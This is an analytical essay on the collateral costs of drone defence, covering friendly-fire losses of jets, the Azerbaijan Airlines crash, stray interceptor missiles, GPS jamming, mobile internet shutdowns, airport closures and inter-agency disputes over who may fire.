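An army that cannot jam a drone has to shoot at it, and the missile and the wreckage fall to the ground. Sometimes the missile hits a friendly aircraft or a house. Governments also cause harm without firing when they close airports and switch off phone networks in case a drone comes. Better weapons can reduce the damage from shooting, but these precautions cause about the same disruption whether ten drones come or none.

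### Jets shot down by their own side

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two Standard Missile-2s at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The crew of the destroyed jet had watched the launch and assumed that the ship was shooting at an attack drone they had also been looking for.

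Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the network through which American ships and aircraft share positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which queries aircraft by radio, also had faults that nobody had properly fixed. The cruiser's crew believed every friendly jet had landed, and they labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown". After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire.

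The Navy's summary, in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training and poor cohesion in the carrier's group. The group lost one of its own jets and, around the same time, shot down two cruise missiles and two one-way attack drones. That night was unusual. If the 220 missiles that Navy ships had fired in the Red Sea by January 2025 include the two fired at the Super Hornets, about 1% were fired at friendly aircraft. But a Super Hornet costs roughly $60 million, as much as 1,700 drones at $35,000 each.

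Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, local time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew ejected safely. The Wall Street Journal's sources said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired. TWZ could not confirm this but thought it was consistent with the damage to one of the jets. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also counts the three as friendly-fire losses.

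JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in apparent friendly fire, American military says* (2026) values the jets at nearly $40 million each, or $120 million together. This is probably too low, because JNS adjusts a $31.1 million price for inflation since 2019, but the Air Force gives that price in 1998 dollars. Adjusting from 1998 gives about $60 million each and more than $180 million together. Even the lower total exceeds the cost of the 2,256 drones the UAE engaged before the April ceasefire, which would be roughly $79 million at $35,000 each.

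In the latest case, an American F-16 pilot ejected on 4 December 2026 after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, describe the assessment as preliminary. Iran first claimed to have shot the jet down and later blamed American fire, according to Cunningham (2026), in *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*. The Pentagon has decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

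American, Israeli and Arab defences stopped about 7,500 Iranian drones and ballistic missiles in the 2026 campaign before the ceasefire. Spread over those interceptions, the loss of the three F-15Es adds roughly $16,000 to $25,000 to the cost of each. That is small compared with a $1 million interceptor but close to the price of a drone. The estimate is uncertain because all three losses came from one incident, and one more mistake could double it.

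### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

The deadliest confirmed mistake in defending against drones hit a civilian airliner. On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan's investigators first reported damage from "external objects". According to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*, their interim report says that parts of a warhead presumably did the damage but that the warhead's origin was impossible to establish.

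President Putin accepted in October 2025 that Russian air defences were responsible for the crash, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025) reports. He said that a Ukrainian drone had been in the air and that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. Russia and Azerbaijan settled the matter in April 2026 by agreeing on compensation, according to Петрова (2026), in *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*.

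The reason for the launch is less certain. Вести.UZ's *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026) attributes it to an accidental triggering of the air-defence system. An Azerbaijani outlet published a leaked note, supposedly by a Russian captain, taking responsibility for passing on an order to fire. An accidental launch would call for better equipment or drill, while an order would point to a failure to identify the aircraft. The note is unverified, and the official account of an accident suits a government that wants to avoid blaming its officers.

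Jamming may have contributed to the crash. Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* says that electronic warfare reportedly cut off the airliner's communications and that the plane disappeared from radar over Russia. If so, jamming meant to confuse drones also removed information that would have let the missile crew identify the aircraft. According to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025), Kazakhstan's preliminary report made the limited recommendation that airlines "assess the risks" of flying where aircraft lose satellite navigation.

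### Telling friend from foe

The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains that when a fighter's radar detects an aircraft, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system automatically sends it a coded query, and a friendly aircraft answers with a coded reply. The codes change on a schedule. Both the Kuwaiti F/A-18 and the American F-15E carry IFF equipment, and nobody has explained publicly why it did not prevent the shootdown.

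A correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal shows that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may also be friendly. Suppose a ship's radar shows 50 friendly aircraft and five attackers, and the attackers never reply. If 2% of the friendly aircraft fail to reply, one of the six silent aircraft is friendly. If a fault silences 20% of the friendly aircraft, ten of the 15 silent aircraft are friendly. Shooting at every silent aircraft would then hit more friends than enemies, even though the system still identifies 80% of friends correctly.

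A second, independent check reduces the error sharply. If the shared position network misses 5% of friendly aircraft, and its failures are unrelated to those of IFF, only 0.1% of friendly aircraft lack both. In the 50-aircraft example, that averages one aircraft every twenty such nights. Independence is hard to achieve, and both systems were degraded around the Gettysburg. A crew that knows one check is down should demand more evidence before it fires, but investigators found that the cruiser's crew wrongly expected both to be working.

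Speed also used to help defenders identify drones, because a Shahed is much slower than a fighter or an airliner, except when those aircraft are near landing. A jet-powered Geran flies at speeds normal for crewed aircraft, so it is harder to identify and leaves defenders less time to do so.

Requiring certainty before firing would save some friendly jets but let more drones through. American officials first thought that the defenders at Tower 22 in Jordan had mistaken the attacking drone for one of their own. The risk of letting one through is easier to accept with drones than with missiles, because the damage from a single Shahed is usually far smaller than the loss of a fighter. When a ship may be facing an anti-ship missile, as the Gettysburg's crew believed, delay could kill hundreds of people.

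### Debris and stray interceptors

The best-documented stray interceptor came down in Poland. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russian drones entered Polish airspace and something struck a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. Officials and the press first blamed a drone. A week later the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile had hit the house, and Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house* (2025) repeated its source's account that it was an unexploded AMRAAM from a Polish F-16.

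Much of that account was also wrong. Prosecutors concluded a year later that the missile was an AIM-9X from an F-35 and that its warhead exploded on impact, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). The blast also damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars but injured nobody. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) adds that the pilot was Dutch and that fighters fired three missiles in the area. Prosecutors may have addressed whether this one missed or malfunctioned in the classified part of their decision.

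Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighter jet missile, not drone, destroyed house roof during Russian incursion* (2025) reports that the roof was the only damage from the incursion and that the village's mayor put the cost of a new one at about 50,000 zlotys, or $14,000. An AIM-9X costs about $647,000, or 46 times as much. The damage would have been much worse if the missile had hit an occupied bedroom, so the repair bill is a poor measure of the risk. One of the three missiles fired hit a house, but three shots are too few to show how often this happens.

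General Roman Polko, a former commander of Poland's special forces, told the newspaper that fighters and their missiles are not designed to destroy drones. He still defended the decision to shoot, because drones that flew on might have struck an arms factory or a block of flats in Lublin. The shots look wasteful in hindsight because most of the drones appear to have been unarmed decoys, but the commander who gave the order could not have known that.

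Other stray interceptors and falling fragments have killed people. In November 2022 a missile killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów, and Polish and NATO officials concluded that Ukraine had probably fired it at incoming Russian missiles. In June 2023 fragments of intercepted Russian missiles killed three people, including a child, outside a Kyiv clinic whose shelter was locked. Saudi Arabia reported in March 2018 that fragments had killed an Egyptian resident of Riyadh after its defences intercepted Houthi missiles.

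All three cases involved missiles, which fall faster than drones and often carry more explosive. They show that debris kills, but they give no rate for drones. Neither do the UAE's figures, which list 1,359 drones as destroyed by 9 March 2026 but do not record where the wreckage fell. If only 1% of those drones had landed on buildings, that would be about 14 drones, compared with 81 that came down in the country without being counted as destroyed.

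Lighter interceptors do less damage when they miss. An AIM-9X weighs about 85 kg, while many interceptor drones weigh a few kilograms and carry a small charge. Some American interceptors catch small drones in a net and carry them away, but a Shahed weighs about 200 kg, which is too heavy for such a net, and its wreckage falls whatever shoots it down.

Where the drone falls matters more. Suppose that wreckage has a 10% chance of hitting a building if it falls on a city and a 0.5% chance if it falls on farmland, and that a hit does $200,000 of damage. The expected damage per kill is $20,000 over the city and $1,000 over farmland, so the defender could spend up to $19,000 more per kill to stop drones before they reach the city. That is nearly three times the $6,667 cost per kill of a cheap interceptor drone. This is a good reason to place radars and interceptor crews well outside cities, even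 when crews closer in would cost less.

### Satellite navigation for aircraft and ships

Defenders spoof or jam satellite signals over wide areas because they rarely know where the next drone will appear. In April 2024 Israel's military acknowledged disrupting GPS as it prepared for an Iranian attack, and phones showed drivers in Tel Aviv as being in Beirut. Most of these drivers were only delayed, but the risk is greater for pilots and ships' crews.

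The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found that the rate of GPS signal loss on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Much of the interference happens near wars, but the figure does not separate jamming used against drones from other jamming. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 after GPS interference forced two flights to turn back. The airport's landing procedure relied on GPS, and Finnair could resume only once there was an alternative. Estonia blamed Russia, which probably jams the region partly to protect its ports and cities.

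Ships are harder to protect because many systems on board use satellite positions. During the war of June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June. Many observers suspected that the interference caused the collision, while the UAE's energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Both explanations could be right if false positions made the misjudgement more likely. Nobody has established who sent the signals, so the collision is weak evidence of harm by a defender.

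### Phones and mobile internet

Drones can use ordinary phone networks to send video and receive commands. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that investigators found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones that came down in Poland. Ukrainian investigators have found Ukrainian cards in Russian drones, and Ukraine used Russian mobile networks to control the drones that attacked Russian air bases in June 2025.

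Russia has mainly responded by switching off mobile internet across whole regions. The Russian monitoring project Na Svyazi counted 2,099 shutdowns in July 2025, up from 69 in May. During a shutdown, card payments, taxi apps and maps can stop working. From October 2025 Russia also blocked mobile data and text messages for 24 hours on foreign SIM cards entering the country, and later on Russian cards that had been abroad or idle. This cuts off drones carrying such cards, but also travellers who have just arrived.

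Blocking particular SIM cards disrupts the public less than a blackout, because most customers keep their service. But the operator must be able to tell a drone's card from a customer's, and the two may look alike. A new card that moves steadily across the country at 180 km/h could be in a drone or on a train. If an operator has 20 million active cards and its filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it cuts off 20,000 people to catch perhaps a few dozen drones. The operator therefore needs a quick way for customers to prove who they are, which is hard to provide when their phones have stopped working.

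Russia has also reduced the harm by letting approved websites and services work during shutdowns. This helps people pay and order taxis, but the state can also use the list of approved sites for censorship. It is unclear how many shutdowns are meant to stop drones. Some have affected regions far from any attack, and drones that navigate by camera or stored route don't need a phone network.

### Closed airports

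Russia closes airports when it detects drones nearby. Over the weekend of 5 to 7 July 2025, its aviation regulator counted 485 cancelled flights, 88 diversions and 1,900 delays. Russian press estimates of the airlines' losses ran as high as 20 billion roubles, or about $250 million. That figure includes refunds to passengers, which are not a loss to the country as a whole, but it leaves out the time passengers lost.

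Flight 8243 is the best argument for these closures, which keep airliners away from air defenses that might mistake them for drones. At $5 million per life, the deaths on that flight would amount to $190 million, somewhat less than the airlines' estimated losses in that single weekend. By this crude measure, shutting many airports for days costs more than it saves unless keeping them open would lead to disasters much more often than the record so far suggests. Closures also protect aircraft from the drones themselves. Short closures around the drones' actual route would keep most of the benefit.

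In Western Europe, airports have closed mostly because of small drones of unknown purpose. Copenhagen's airport closed for nearly four hours in September 2025, affecting about 20,000 passengers. Munich's closed on two consecutive nights the next month, affecting nearly 10,000. London's Gatwick closed on and off for more than 30 hours in December 2018, and police found neither a drone nor a pilot. The airline easyJet estimated its losses from the Gatwick closures at £15 million, about $19 million.

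The table compares three disruptions with the price of drones. It uses the manufacturer's reported price of $55,000 for a Ukrainian FP-1 and assumes $2,000 for the Gatwick drone, which may not have existed. The internet figure comes from the website Top10VPN, which estimated that internet shutdowns of every kind cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025.

| Disruption | Estimated cost | Price per drone | Drones the same money would buy |
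|---|---|---|---|
| Russian airports, 5 to 7 July 2025 | up to $250 million | $55,000 | about 4,500 |
| Russian internet, average day in 2025 | about $33 million | $55,000 | about 590 |
| Gatwick, easyJet's losses only | about $19 million | $2,000 | about 9,500 |

The airport losses equal the price of about 1,500 drones a day, nearly three times the roughly 530 that Russia claimed to destroy on an average day in November 2026. Unless Ukraine launched far more drones that weekend than Russia claims to destroy now, the closures cost Russia more than the drones cost Ukraine. The internet figure is less reliable because it rests on general estimates of how much economic activity depends on the internet, and home connections often kept working during mobile shutdowns. Even if the true cost was a third of the estimate, it would equal the price of about 200 long-range drones a day.

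These disruptions cost the attacker nothing beyond the drones themselves. A defence that intercepted every drone would still face them if each alarm closed the same airports.

### Who may fire

Late on 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civilian airspace, ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, because of a dispute about permission. It lifted the closure within eight hours, according to IBTimes UK's *The Real Reason Why El Paso Airspace Was Shut Down* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Says Cartel Drone Prompted Brief El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026) reported that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, instead blamed "a cartel drone incursion".

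Officials who spoke anonymously instead described a dispute between agencies. NPR (2026) reported that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a laser against a suspected cartel drone. DW reported that the FAA feared the laser could endanger air traffic and had planned to discuss it with the Pentagon on 20 February, but that the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval. *What to know about the counter drone technology* (Canadian Press, 2026), an Associated Press explainer, also says that CBP had not coordinated with the FAA.

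The target may have been a balloon rather than a drone, according to one source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026). Accounts also differ on whether the laser hit anything. The anonymous officials' version is more convincing than Duffy's, because several news organisations heard it from separate officials and because a neutralised drone would not explain a ten-day closure. No injuries from the beam have been reported, so all the known harm came from the airspace closure.

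Two weeks later, the American military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to the border agency, and the FAA closed more airspace near El Paso, according to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The military has to notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in American airspace. That requirement protects airliners, but it could not have saved the border agency's drone, because the FAA was not the agency flying it. Before firing, the military needed to know which drones its own government had in the air.

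More people will soon be making such decisions, because the SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence law for 2026, extends the power to stop drones to trained state and local police. This should speed up the response at stadiums and prisons, where soldiers are rarely nearby. It also multiplies the number of agencies whose drones and weapons must be tracked together, and coordination failed at El Paso with only three agencies involved.

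Under Poland's rules, the military decides whether to fire. The operational commander of the armed forces ordered the shot that hit the house in Wyryki-Wola, and prosecutors found that he and the pilots had acted lawfully. Polko wants the duty commander to keep that freedom and thinks politicians are unwilling to take responsibility. A commander who feared prosecution for every stray missile would probably hold fire too often. But the ruling leaves the householder with no public explanation of whether the pilot or the missile failed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the rules need changing.
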